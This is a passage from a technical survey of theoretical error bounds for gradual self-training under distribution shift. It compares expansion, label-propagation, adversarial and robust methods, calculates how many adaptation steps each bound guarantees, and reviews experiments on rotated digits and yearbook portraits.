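This theorem covers one round on one domain, but a bound for a chain must also limit the mistakes that each shift adds. The student's inconsistency provides that limit if every example moves by at most r within its class and the class proportions stay fixed. If the student is right about an example x before the move and wrong after it, the student's prediction changes somewhere in B(x), so x already counted towards the inconsistency.

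The training objective limits this inconsistency. It gives disagreement a weight of (c + 1)/(c − 1) and inconsistency a weight of 2c/(c − 1). The true labelling has a disagreement of e and an inconsistency of at most μ, and the student's weighted sum can be no higher. It follows that the student's inconsistency is at most (c + 1)/(2c)·e′ + μ. With unlimited data, the share q_t of wrong pseudo-labels in domain t then satisfies

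q_(t+1) ≤ (3c + 1)/(c(c − 1))·q_t + 4c/(c − 1)·μ.

This factor is below 1 when c is above about 4.2. At c = 6 it is 0.63, and with μ = 0.1% the bound on wrong pseudo-labels falls towards 1.3% as the chain gets longer. With two equally common classes, the cap allows c = 6 if at most 8% of the initial pseudo-labels are wrong.

The doubling example can satisfy the expansion assumption. With a radius of 2, all the positives are neighbours of one another, and a boundary at −5 separates the classes with no point within 2 of it, so μ is 0. The old classifier h(x) = x has an inconsistency of 50%, because every positive lies within 2 of its boundary. The classifier h(x) = x + 5 has an inconsistency of 0, so training switches to it in domain 1 and the error drops to zero. This improvement comes from the change of algorithm. With a radius below 0.99, the group at −0.98 has no neighbours in the even-numbered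 domains, so the expansion assumption fails.

The choice of radius therefore matters, but unlabelled data are not enough to make it. A classifier's inconsistency can be measured without labels, but expansion is a property of each true class, and the limit of one third applies to the teacher's true error. Expansion is also a property of the whole distribution rather than the sample, in which high-dimensional examples are usually too far apart to be neighbours. To look for evidence of expansion, Wei and colleagues searched all the possible outputs of an image generator for correctly classified neighbours of misclassified images. They found neighbours much closer than any in a set of 100,000 generated images. They also prove expansion for spherical Gaussian classes, with a factor of 1.5 at a small radius and 6 at three times that radius.

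### Label propagation from an inaccurate teacher

In *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021) remove the teacher's error rate from the bound. They divide the data into components, such as breeds within the class of dogs. Each component has one true label and includes examples from both source and target. The teacher may be entirely wrong on the target, but on every source component it must predict the correct label more often than any other label, by a margin of at least γ.

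Their algorithm makes consistency a strict requirement. Among the classifiers with an inconsistency of at most μ, it chooses the one that agrees best with the teacher on the source. If each component's share of the target is at most m times its share of the source, and every group of up to half a component expands by a factor c, the target error is at most

max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) · 8mμ/γ.

For example, a teacher that correctly labels 75% of each component in a two-class problem has a lead of 0.5. With c = 3, m = 1 and μ = 0.1%, the bound is 4.8%. The teacher's error affects the result only through γ, so the growth factor is 0 as long as the teacher keeps a lead.

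Keeping the lead through a chain also requires that no component be too small relative to the error. The theorem limits only the total error, so the student may still mislabel a small component completely and have no lead on it as the next teacher. In the example, an error of 4.8% leaves a lead of 0.5 on every component only if each makes up at least 19% of the domain. Real classes with many small subgroups would not satisfy this condition.

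The theory also suggests replacing the chain with a single round on pooled data, because Cai and colleagues allow a separate unlabelled dataset to connect source and target. Suppose this dataset is an equal mix of all T + 1 domains, and neighbours are never more than one domain apart. Adding its neighbours to the first half of the chain then adds only one domain, so c is at most about 1 + 2/(T + 1). The resulting bound is at least about 4(T + 1)(T + 2)·mμ/γ, which grows with the square of T, far slower than exponentially. However, pooling requires each region of the input space to keep the same true label throughout, so it cannot handle two classes that gradually swap places. Gradual self-training can handle this case in the Gaussian theorem.

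The doubling example satisfies these assumptions with a radius of 2, and its starting classifier has a lead of 0.96 on the positives. As with the previous theorem, nobody can check the components or their expansion without labels. The approach has some experimental support from a 30-class image task with different subgroups in source and target. A consistency-based method reached 72.6% accuracy on the target, compared with 56.7% for training on the source alone and 64.0% for the better of two methods that align the two distributions.

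### Adversarial self-training

Consistency is closely related to adversarial training, which fits each pseudo-label at the worst point within a small radius of the input. Shi and Liu bound the adversarial loss after one step by the loss before it plus four terms:

- the lowest adversarial loss that any allowed classifier has on the pseudo-labels,
- the lowest combined loss that a single classifier has on the true labels of both domains,
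- a measure of the shift, which is the most by which any classifier's loss against the old classifier's labels can rise from one domain to the next,
- a sampling error.

This bound has a growth factor of 1 and, unlike the additive bound of 2022, does not assume that the new classifier fits every pseudo-label. The first and third terms can be estimated from unlabelled data, but estimating the second requires true labels from both domains. The bound applies to the doubling example, where the error can still double because the shift term grows with the batches.

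This bound does not explain why adversarial training would help, since the adversarial loss on any set of labels is at least as high as the ordinary loss. A separate theorem about two Gaussian classes on a line explains it better. The classes are centred at −μ and μ, where μ is a distance, and the best threshold is 0. The old classifier's threshold, w, is slightly to one side of 0. Ordinary training on that classifier's pseudo-labels returns w again. Adversarial training with radius ε moves the threshold towards 0 by ε, or to 0 itself if w is closer than ε.

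The reason is that a threshold within ε of w has an adversarial error equal to the share of examples within ε of that threshold. Training therefore moves the threshold to the point within ε of w that has the fewest examples around it, which lies towards the midpoint between the classes. If both classes drift together by a distance δ per step, the threshold's distance from the optimum changes by δ − ε per step, but never falls below 0. If ε is at least δ, the classifier keeps up with the drift indefinitely. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, it falls behind by 0.05 per step.

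Small groups near the boundary can still make this method fail. In the doubling example with the ramp loss, a radius of 0.1 corrects the mistake in domain 5, when a batch of 2% arrives near a wrong group of 2.5%. But if each batch is only three quarters the size of the wrong group, keeping the wrong labels still gives a lower loss than correcting them. The error can then grow by a factor of 1.75 every two steps, which is slower but still exponential.

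In the experiments on rotated digits, ordinary gradual self-training reached 90.1% accuracy, and adversarial training in every domain reached 90.6%. Starting adversarial training at the ninth domain gave the best result, 97.2%. Shi and Liu chose that starting point using labelled validation images from the target, which would not be available in a real chain. The 97.2% therefore shows what the method can achieve with good tuning, while the gain without tuning was half a percentage point.

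### Robust training within a family of distributions

Saberi and colleagues perturb the whole distribution, rather than each input separately as in adversarial training, and consider only perturbations that keep it within a known family. At each step, their algorithm uses a form of distributionally robust optimization: it chooses the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over all distributions in the family within a certain distance of the pseudo-labelled data. This distance is the average distance moved plus a penalty of λ for each label changed.

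Their compatibility function g(η) is an upper limit on the lowest worst-case error that a classifier can achieve when the distribution may move by η within the family. A slowly rising g means that one classifier can serve all nearby members reasonably well. If consecutive domains are at most η apart, and e_t is the guaranteed error at step t, then with unlimited data

e_(t+1) ≤ g(2λ·e_t + η).

The proof uses the triangle inequality twice. If a fraction e_t of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the pseudo-labelled domain is at most λ·e_t from the true current domain. The next domain is at most η from the true current domain, so a search of radius λ·e_t + η around the pseudo-labelled domain includes it. Every domain in that search is within 2λ·e_t + η of the true current domain, and g bounds the worst-case error over that range.

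If g(η) is at most g_0 + β·η, the growth factor is 2λβ. Saberi and colleagues take β = 1/(3λ), which gives a factor of 2/3 and an error of at most 3g_0 + η/λ for a chain of any length.

Without the family constraint, this is impossible. For any classifier, an adversary with a budget of η can change the labels of a share η/λ of the examples the classifier gets right. So β is at least 1/λ and the growth factor is at least 2, as in the 2020 theorem. This lower bound supports the paper's warning about exponential growth better than its formula for the unconstrained Gaussian case does. That formula depends on T only through η^(1/2^T), which approaches 1 as T grows, so its value levels off.

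With the constraint, error does not accumulate in the Gaussian case. The classes are spherical, with centres at least L from the origin and spread σ, and g is at most exp(−L²/(18σ²)) for every η up to L/3. Since this limit does not rise with η, the growth factor is 0 in that range, provided λ is not too large. The limit is loose. At L = 6σ it is 13.5%, while the best classifier gets about one example in a billion wrong. The proof also does not rule out that the final classifier has every label reversed, but one labelled target example would show whether it does, with high probability.

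With finite samples, the sampling error has a growth factor of (4L²/σ²)·exp(−L²/(18σ²)). This factor is 0.58 at L = 11σ and 1.55 at L = 10σ, so a small change in class separation determines whether the bound stays finite on a long chain.

Saberi and colleagues suggest that a family with hard margins would also prevent errors from accumulating, but a margin alone is not enough. Suppose the negatives are at −10, most positives are at 1, and a small group of positives is at −5. If the small group were negative instead, a linear classifier could still separate the classes with a wide margin, so both versions belong to the family. The distance between the two versions is only λ times the group's share, yet every classifier gets the group wrong in one of them, so β is again at least 1/λ. The factor can fall below 1 only if the family excludes small groups that could plausibly have either label,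 and the doubling example depends on such groups.

A second result covers a broader family in which most examples move smoothly together and the best classifier has an error of at most alpha*. For this family, the final error is of order alpha* + η for any T. Smooth movement also excludes the doubling example, where small batches move away from the rest of their class. Unlabelled data is enough to detect some departures from this family, but not to check whether the two classes move as assumed.

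In experiments on digits rotated in steps of 15 degrees, accuracy in the last domain was 8 percentage points higher than with ordinary gradual self-training. The implementation generated its perturbations with affine image transformations, which include rotations. This choice built useful information about the drift into the method, so the gain may be smaller when the form of the drift is unknown.

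### Rejecting doubtful examples

Most experiments already use a simpler defence, which is to filter out low-confidence predictions. Kumar and colleagues, for example, leave out the least confident 10% of examples at each step. *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) analyses this filtering with a bound that splits the excess error on the target into a penalty for rejected examples, the pseudo-label error on accepted ones, the shift, the sampling error and a regularization term.

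The first two terms trade off against each other. Suppose 40 of 1,000 pseudo-labels are wrong, and 30 of those are among the 100 least confident. Rejecting those 100 lowers the share of wrong training labels from 4% to about 1.1%. But the new classifier then has no labels for a tenth of the domain, and without further assumptions it could misclassify that entire tenth.

In the doubling example, the true error can grow even with zero error on the accepted examples. In domain 1, a 10% cut removes the wrongly labeled group at −0.98, the new batch at 0.01 and some of the positives at 1. The remaining pseudo-labels are all correct, and every boundary from −9 to 0 fits them perfectly. Training may therefore keep the old boundary at 0, in which case the batch crosses it as before.

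The 2026 paper reports that, under mild conditions, the coverage penalty and the pseudo-label error accumulate only logarithmically. A sum over T rounds grows that slowly only if later rounds contribute less on average, for example if round t contributes an amount proportional to 1/t. With a fixed rejection rate and steady drift, there is no general reason for the contributions to shrink, so the result is most relevant where the filtering or the classifier improves along the chain.

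Measuring coverage requires no labels, and the filter can set it directly. Pseudo-label error is harder to measure. Confidence scores can be used to estimate it if they are calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. But calibration can fail after a shift, and checking it requires labels from the new domain.

The best rejection rate also depends on the training method. When Shi and Liu rejected fewer than 10% of the examples, ordinary gradual self-training became less accurate. But on rotated digits, the accuracy of adversarial self-training rose from 96.7% to 97.2% when they lowered the rejection rate from 10% to 5%, even though the training set then included more wrong labels.

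### Adding some true labels

True labels in the later domains address the cause of error accumulation. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms and Theory for Supervised Gradual Domain Adaptation*, assume n labelled examples from each domain before the target. Their bound is the sum of the target loss of a classifier fitted to all the domains together, sampling terms, and 3TΔ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the example. It grows linearly with the path length, which they present as an improvement on the exponential bound for unlabelled chains.

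The comparison with the additive bound is less favourable. For a path length of 0.1 and K = R = 1, the shift term is 0.42 with labels, compared with 0.14 in the additive bound without them. An even simpler method, training only on the last labelled domain, has a better guarantee when n is large. Its loss on that domain is at most alpha* plus sampling error, and the move to the target adds at most √2·Δ. No error accumulates across domains, so the growth factor is 0. Older domains are useful mainly when n is small. For instance, pooling the last four domains halves the sampling error but adds a few steps of drift.

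A mixture of true labels and pseudo-labels lies between these cases. Suppose training gives a weight ω to pseudo-labels and 1 − ω to true labels from the same domain. Wrong pseudo-labels on a share q of the examples can then change the training loss by at most ω·q. With that change, the 2020 proof gives a growth factor of

2ω/(1 − sR).

At sR = 0.5 the factor is 4ω, so it falls below 1 when more than three quarters of the weight is on true labels. A hundred labelled examples could be given that weight, but the sampling error would then be close to that of a sample of only a hundred.

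The doubling example requires less help from true labels. Continuing to misclassify the small group adds (1 − ω) times the group's share to the loss on true labels, while correcting the error adds ω times that share to the loss on pseudo-labels. With half the weight on true labels, these amounts are equal, but the old classifier has other losses, so a correct classifier has a lower total loss. Training therefore produces a correct classifier for any batch size, as long as the labelled sample is large enough to represent the small group.

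Pandey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity*, describe a similar mixture with a simpler model. Their systems label every pixel of an image, using a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones in each session. The student's error is (1 − ω)·ε_0 + ω·(teacher's error), where ε_0 is the error from training on the labelled data alone. The teacher is a running average of past students that keeps a share θ of its old state at each update. Its error then has a growth factor of

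θ + (1 − θ)·ω,

which is below 1 whenever true labels have any weight at all, and the error converges to ε_0.

This looks much stronger than the factor of 2ω/(1 − sR), but it assumes that errors mix in proportion to the weights. The earlier examples show that a student can add new mistakes to the ones it copies. The model's steps are also training iterations within a session, not domains, and it has no term for shift. If each new domain added a fixed error d to the pseudo-labels and the same mixing rule held, the student's error would settle at ε_0 + ω·d/(1 − ω). This equals ε_0 + d with equal weights and ε_0 + 9d with 90% of the weight on pseudo-labels.

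Pandey and colleagues also filter the pseudo-labels. They accept one only if the prediction is confident and the pixel's features resemble the average features of that class in the labelled data. For a coverage f and a precision p, the share of accepted labels that are correct, their formula for the final error is

ε_0·(1 − fω)/(1 − fω(1 − p)).

This is below ε_0 for any precision above zero. With f = 0.8 and ω = 0.5, the formula predicts that pseudo-labels that are 90% wrong lower the error by 6%. This happens because it multiplies the share of wrong labels by the teacher's error, which makes wrong labels look nearly harmless. If wrong labels instead add their full share to the error, filtering helps only when 1 − p is below ε_0, that is, when the accepted labels are more accurate than a model trained on the labelled data alone. Checking this requires labelled examples from the current domain,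 and this setting provides few of them.

In the final session of the medical experiments, giving a standard segmentation network unlabelled scans as well raised the method's score for overlap with the true regions from 0.324 to 0.368, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the session before, when the data changed abruptly from CT to MRI scans, the unlabelled scans raised the score from 0.025 to 0.058, so filtered pseudo-labels did little to help the network across a large shift.

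## How many steps each bound allows

When the two classes are equally common, guessing has an error of 0.5, so a bound stops being useful once it reaches that value. A chain's guaranteed length is the number of steps it can take before the bound reaches 0.5. The limit should be lower for unequal classes. If 10% of the examples are positive, always answering "negative" gives an error of only 0.1. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below use a starting loss alpha_0 of 0.01, alpha* = 0, R = K = 1, and a failure probability delta of 0.05.

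### The exponential bound

With unlimited data, the 2020 recursion reduces to L_T ≤ beta^T·alpha_0, which stays below 0.5 as long as

T < ln(0.5/alpha_0)/ln(beta).

At sR = 0.2, beta is 2.5. The bound is 39% after four steps and 98% after five, so the guaranteed length is 4. Smaller shifts add at most one step, because beta cannot fall below 2, where the guaranteed length is 5.

| Starting loss | beta just above 2 | beta = 2.5 | beta = 4 | beta = 10 |
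|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Halving the starting loss adds ln(2)/ln(beta) to the right-hand side of the formula. This is never more than 1, so it allows at most one more step. Raising alpha* from 0 to 1% reduces the number of allowed steps by one at both beta = 2 and beta = 2.5.

Finite samples shorten the chain much further. With n = 2,000 and a complexity constant of B = 1, the sampling error u is 15.0% for a single step. Corollary 3.3 of Kumar and colleagues gives 2.5² × (1% + 15.0%), which is just over 100%, so the bound is vacuous from the first step. The recursion behind the corollary is tighter. It gives 17.5% after one step and 61% after two, for a guaranteed length of 1.

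The next table shows how many unlabelled examples each domain must supply for the recursion to stay below 0.5 at beta = 2.5.

| Steps | Examples needed per domain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 3,100 |
| 3 | 40,500 |
| 4 | 2.8 million |
| 5 | No number is enough |

If the starting loss were 0, the second step would multiply the required sample by about 13, the third by 8 and the fourth by 7. On longer chains, the multiple would approach beta², or 6.25. The increases are larger here because the starting loss also grows, which leaves less room for sampling error.

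### The additive bound

Write c for the constant in the sampling term of the 2022 bound. The bound is then

L_T ≤ alpha_0 + K·√(R² + 1)·TΔ + c·T/√n.

The guaranteed length depends on whether the chain is open-ended or has a fixed target. In an open-ended chain, such as a sensor that keeps ageing, each step adds a shift of Δ, and the bound stays below 0.5 while

T < (0.5 − alpha_0)/(K·√(R² + 1)·Δ + c/√n).

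| Shift per step Δ | n = 2,000 | n = 1,000,000 | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 13 | 32 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 202 | 346 |

This table uses c = 1. With unlimited data, a shift one tenth as large allows a chain about ten times longer. With 2,000 examples per domain, the length cannot exceed 21, even with no shift.

If the source and target are fixed, the path length P = TΔ is fixed too, and the condition becomes

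T < (0.5 − alpha_0 − K·√(R² + 1)·P)·√n/c.

For P = 0.1 and c = 1, this allows 15 steps at n = 2,000 and 348 at n = 1,000,000. Doubling the number of steps takes four times as many examples per domain. The number of steps is also sensitive to R. At R = 5, the starting loss and the path alone bring the bound to 52%, so no sample size allows even one step.

A sampling constant of c = 1 is optimistic. The constants in the 2020 theorem put c between 6 and 8, and the additive bound then allows 2 steps along the same path at n = 2,000 and 44 at n = 1,000,000. With the same constants and beta = 2.5, the exponential recursion allows 1 step at the smaller sample size and 3 at the larger. Most of the additive bound's advantage therefore appears only with very large samples.

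The total number of unlabelled examples is often fixed, so more domains mean fewer examples in each. Wang and colleagues had 42,000 images for the intermediate domains of their rotated digits. Dividing that many examples equally among all T domains gives n = 42,000/T, and with c = 1 the bound allows 17 steps of about 2,500 images each. The largest allowed T grows only with the cube root of the total, so twice as many images would lengthen the chain by about a quarter.

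All these additive counts assume that each new classifier reproduces its pseudo-labels exactly, an assumption that fails for hard labels. The weaker additive bound for hard labels, derived earlier for the ramp loss, allows 4 steps on a path of 0.1 and 31 on a path of 0.01, even with unlimited data.

In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) bound the target loss by the sum of the source loss, a multiple of the path length in feature space, and the lowest combined loss that one classifier can have on source and target. The bound has no sampling term, so for a fixed path it would permit any number of steps. However, the theorem assumes that the classifier and encoder stay fixed, while their method retrains the encoder at every step, and the bound does not include the error this adds.

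### The same path in one step or ten

Suppose every example moves a total distance of 0.1 in a straight line. The table compares covering this distance in one step and in ten equal steps, with c = 1 in both bounds.

| Bound | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, unlimited data | 2.2% | 1,132% |
| Exponential, n = 2,000 | 4.5% | about 3,600% |
| Additive, unlimited data | 15.1% | 15.1% |
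| Additive, n = 2,000 | 17.4% | 37.5% |

At n = 2,000, the ten-step chain uses ten times as much data as the single step. If each of the ten domains had 200 examples instead, the additive bound would be 86%.

Dividing this path lowers neither bound. For a fixed path, adding steps never lowers the additive bound, and it lowers the 2020 bound only when the steps are nearly as long as the theorem allows.

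Wang and colleagues derive a best number of steps that is in effect the fewest their cap on the average step allows. If the distance between source and target is 0.1 and the cap is 0.01, the best number is ten.

*Pave Your Own Path*, a 2025 paper on graph data, chooses the number of stages by balancing accumulated training error against the error due to the shift. A model that is more sensitive to shifts therefore needs more stages. For any given number of stages, the best intermediate graphs are evenly spaced along the shortest path.

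The 2020 bound is also lower when the steps are equal. If the data move 0.8 in two steps, the product of the two beta factors is 11.1 for two steps of 0.4 and 14.8 for steps of 0.1 and 0.7. The additive bound is the same for both. Huang and colleagues tested a single intermediate domain on digits rotated by 60 degrees, and accuracy was highest and most stable when that domain was near 30 degrees.

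### Growth factors near and below 1

The exact value of the growth factor a matters most when it is near 1. The table uses the earlier recursion e_(t+1) ≤ a·e_t + b, with a starting error of 1% and a new error b of 1% per step.

| Growth factor a | Steps before the bound passes 50% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 1.1 | 17 |
| 1 | 49 |
| 0.99 | 67 |
| 0.98 or less | No limit |

The bound allows an unlimited chain only if the factor a is below 1 and the bound's limit, b/(1 − a), is at most 50%. With b = 0.01, the limit is 100% at a = 0.99, so the guaranteed length is finite. At a = 0.9 the limit is 10%, which meets the condition.

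Some theorems stop applying before the error reaches 0.5, because their assumptions hold only while the error is small. The expansion bound derived earlier has a growth factor of 0.63 at c = 6, but with two equally common classes it requires that at most about 8% of the pseudo-labels be wrong. The bound stays within that limit indefinitely if μ, the share of examples too close to another class, is below about 0.6%. If μ is larger, the theorem may stop applying after some number of steps, even though the formula still gives a value below 50%.

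Excess error can also shrink slowly when the growth factor is below 1. In the model of Pandey and colleagues, the growth factor is 0.995 if the teacher keeps 99% of its old state at each update and pseudo-labels get half the training weight. The teacher's excess error then takes about 138 updates to halve.

### Fresh labels every k steps

Labels from later domains can restart the count of self-training steps. Suppose every k-th domain has a labelled set, and training on it brings the loss back down to r. There are then k − 1 self-training steps between labelled domains. If k − 1 is no more than the guaranteed length for a starting loss of r, the bound stays below 0.5 however long the chain is.

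With r = 1%, beta = 2.5 and unlimited unlabelled data, k can be 5, which means labels in every fifth domain. The bound rises from 1% to 2.5%, 6.3%, 15.6% and 39.1%, then returns to 1% at the next labelled domain. Keeping it below 10% requires labels in every third domain. Under the additive bound, with a shift of 0.01 per step, n = 2,000 and c = 1, labels in every fourteenth domain are enough to keep the bound below 50%. With finite samples, each cycle has its own chance of failure, so a guarantee that holds across twenty cycles with 95% probability needs a delta of 0.05/20 in each.

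The labelled sets may have to be large. Under the 2020 constants, training from scratch to within 1% of the best loss takes about 450,000 labels. With 2,000 labels, r is 15%, which allows one self-training step before the next labelled set.

Measuring the current classifier's loss takes far fewer labels than training a new one. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one, 600 fresh labels are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true ramp loss is at most 5 percentage points above the measured loss. Reducing that margin to 1 point takes about 15,000 labels. If the measured loss is 3%, the step count can restart from a loss of 8% without retraining, and at beta = 2.5 two more steps bring the bound to 50%. If the measured loss is high, the same labels can be used for retraining.

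A learner can also choose which examples to label. *Online Continual Adaptation with Active Self-Training* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) studies a stream in which every example may come from a new distribution. Its algorithm requests a label with probability σ/(σ + |h(x)|), where h(x) is the score and a larger σ means more requests. At σ = 0.1, the probability is 1/2 for a score of 0.1 and 1/10 for a score of 0.9. One model learns only from these true labels and supplies pseudo-labels for a second model, which makes the predictions.

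When some classifier separates the classes with a sufficient margin in every round, the expected number of wrong pseudo-labels has a bound that depends on σ, the starting classifier, and the total distance that the best classifier moves, but not on the number of rounds. The doubling example suits this method because each batch stops at 0.01, before it crosses the boundary. At σ = 0.1, the learner would request labels for about 91% of the points in this example.

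Zhou and colleagues also bound dynamic regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best classifier for each round. They prove that for any algorithm without labels, there are streams of this kind on which regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, so the average excess loss does not fall towards zero. If the learner can query labels, regret in the separable case grows at most like T^(2/3), and the average excess loss does fall towards zero.

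Two streams show why labels are necessary. In one stream nothing changes, and in the other the two classes swap places once. The inputs look the same in both, so a learner without labels makes the same predictions. After the swap, each prediction is wrong in one of the two streams, so the learner's average error is at least 50% in at least one of them. This is consistent with the guarantee of zero loss under small steps, because Zhou and colleagues limit the total change in probability but allow examples to jump any distance.

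On the yearbook portraits, their method reached 93.7% accuracy with labels for 3.8% of the images, compared with 94.0% for a standard online method that used every label. Choosing the same number of labels at random lowered the accuracy of their method to 92.7%.

### Guaranteed lengths are not forecasts

If the assumptions hold, a chain's error stays below 50% for at least the guaranteed number of steps, apart from the small failure probability, and it may stay there much longer. Even the doubling example, which was built to make errors grow, takes 14 steps to reach 50%, far more than the exponential bound guarantees. In experiments, Kumar and colleagues ran 20-step chains with 2,000 images per domain and still obtained accurate classifiers.

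A chain can also fail before its calculated length if one of the constants is wrong. Suppose s is estimated as 0.2, which allows 4 steps, but a small group of examples moves 0.5 at each step. The correct beta is then 4, which allows only 2 steps. If the group moves by more than 1/R, the 2020 theorem does not apply. A long guaranteed length under the additive bound is also not a reason to adapt, because the unadapted classifier has an equal or better bound.

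### Which constants can be estimated without labels

| Quantity | What source labels and unlabelled later data can provide |
|---|---|
| Starting loss alpha_0 | An estimate from held-out source examples |
| Lipschitz constant R | The length of w for a linear classifier, and an upper limit for a network |
| Complexity constant B | An estimate from random signs on unlabelled inputs |
| Per-step shift s | A lower limit |
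| Path length TΔ | A lower limit |
| Best loss alpha* | No reliable estimate |
| Current error | An estimate that depends on assumptions about the shift |

The two shift measures are the main obstacle because they depend on labels in the later domains. If the class proportions stay fixed, the W-infinity distance between the overall input distributions is at most s, since combining the moves within each class gives one way to move the whole distribution. The 2020 guarantee therefore does not apply if the overall distance is above 1/R, but a small distance is not enough to establish the guarantee, because the classes may have swapped places. The distance between inputs alone is likewise at most the distance that includes labels, so a step count based on unlabelled data can be too high.

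Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar limit for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. They construct two target domains with the same inputs, but only one of them has examples of a given class in a region where that class scores poorly. So the score threshold needed to cover, say, 90% of the class differs between the domains, and more unlabelled data cannot show which is right.

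With labels, their procedure can estimate the threshold for each class. For two classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, it needs at least 42 labels per class to give a finite threshold. Halving the permitted error in the threshold takes about four times as many labels. These estimates could show how far most scores have moved within a class. But s depends on the longest move, and a sample can easily miss a rare group that moves further.

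Huang and colleagues estimate the part of the path length that can be measured from unlabelled data. Their method learns a flow that maps one domain's features to the next domain's, and the square root of the flow's average squared speed is an upper bound on the W-1 distance between the two feature distributions. The combined-loss term accounts for changes in the labels, but computing it requires target labels.

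The current error would be the most useful quantity to know. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation between target inputs and labels. For example, suppose the inputs form two overlapping clusters and one cluster becomes more common. Either one class has become more common, or the inputs have changed while the labelling rule stayed the same. The classifier's error differs between these two cases, even though the available data are identical.

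Average thresholded confidence is a practical method for predicting a classifier's error on target data. It uses labelled source examples that the classifier did not train on. If the classifier gets 2% of them wrong, the method sets a confidence threshold that 2% of them fall below. If 7% of the target examples fall below the same threshold, the predicted target error is 7%. In tests across several kinds of image and language data, its estimates were 2 to 4 times more accurate than those of earlier methods.

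In the doubling example, this method would give early warning. The classifier first changes in domain 12. Before then, the method predicts the error correctly in every even-numbered domain. In odd-numbered domains, it already counts the batch that is about to cross, so in domain 11 it predicts an error of 32.5%, the actual error one step later.

Retraining makes the method less dependable, because Garg and colleagues designed it for a fixed classifier. In the two-point example, direct self-training on domain 2 produces a classifier that is wrong on every example but has a score of size 1 on each, so the method predicts zero error with the old threshold of 1. Resetting the threshold on the source data after each retraining would catch this failure, but it would raise a false alarm when the two spherical classes gradually swap places. A classifier that had followed them correctly would get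 about 98% of the source examples wrong, and the method would predict the same error on the target, where the actual error is about 2%.

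## What experiments show about long chains

Experimenters keep the target's true labels for testing, so they can measure the error that the theorems only bound. Most published chains have at most a few dozen rounds of self-training, and on most of them the error grows much more slowly than the 2020 bound allows. In longer runs, some models end up worse than if they had not been adapted, and those that stay accurate usually keep using some true labels or a copy of the original model during adaptation.

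### Rotated digits and portraits

For their main test, Kumar and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 5,000 labelled digits rotated by 0 to 5 degrees. They then adapted it on 42,000 unlabelled digits whose rotation rose steadily from 5 to 60 degrees, and tested it on digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Each digit appeared at only one angle, so the network could not track an image across angles. With 2,000 images per round, the chain had 21 rounds of about 2.6 degrees each. The chain of yearbook portraits had 7 rounds.

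| Method | Accuracy on rotated digits | Accuracy on portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted classifier | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images, pooled | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

All the self-training methods ran for the same number of rounds. On the digits, the target-only method also had as many unlabelled images as the gradual one, so neither extra training nor extra data explains the 55-point difference. The advantage on the portraits is less secure, because it fell from 7 points to 3 when Kumar and colleagues trained every method for 50% more passes over the data. Target-only self-training rose to 80.7%, while gradual self-training stayed at 83.9%.

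The 2020 theorem does not strictly cover either experiment. It assumes two classes in fixed proportions, but the digits have ten classes and the proportion of female students in the portraits changes over time. The network minimizes cross-entropy instead of the ramp loss, and training continues from the old weights rather than finding the best classifier in a class. Dropout (switching off random units during training) and batch normalization (rescaling a layer's outputs) regularize the network but do not fix a value of R. The experiments can therefore show whether the bound is a useful guide to practice, but they cannot confirm or refute it.

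### How fast the error grew

In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues rotated the same set of digits in 20 steps of 3 degrees. The table shows growth rates calculated from their final accuracies and an assumed starting error of 2.5%. That assumption is based on similar networks, which got 97% to 98% of unseen source images right.

| Images per domain | Final accuracy | Final error | Growth factor per step | Or points added per step |
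|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 93.1% | 6.9% | 1.05 | 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 1.06 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 87.4% | 12.6% | 1.08 | 0.51 |

With a growth factor of 2, a starting error of 2.5% would pass 50% at the fifth step. To finish at 12.6% after twenty doublings, the error would have to start at about one misclassified image in eight million.

The true starting error was probably below 2.5%, since the network had already trained on these images, with their true labels, before they were rotated. A starting error of 0.1% would raise the growth factors to between 1.24 and 1.27, still well below 2. The last two columns fit the results equally well, because the starting and final errors alone are not enough to determine whether old mistakes multiplied or each step added a fixed number of new ones. To tell which happened, we would need the error at the angles in between.

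More data made the result worse, although the sampling terms in both bounds shrink as n grows. Regularization had a much larger effect than sample size. Without dropout and batch normalization during self-training, final accuracy was 53.6% to 55.7% at all three sample sizes, which corresponds to a growth factor of about 1.16. This agrees with the 2020 theory, in which each round must restore the margin and unlimited data cannot replace regularization.

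Kumar and colleagues also repeated the main test with 1,000 images per round, which doubled the number of rounds. Accuracy on the digits was 90.4% (±2.0 points) after 42 rounds, no worse than after 21. Accuracy on the portraits was 83.8% after 14 rounds, the same as after 7. In the 2020 bound, by contrast, 21 extra rounds multiply the starting loss by at least 2 million. Within this range, the error seems to depend on how far the data move, not on the number of rounds, as in the shift term of the additive bound. But that term is no larger for the unadapted classifier, which got 64% of the digits wrong in the same test.

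Filtering causes some of the slow growth in error. When every round also kept the least confident 10% of examples, final accuracy was 80.3% on the digits and 81.7% on the portraits.

### The portraits chain fails three rounds later

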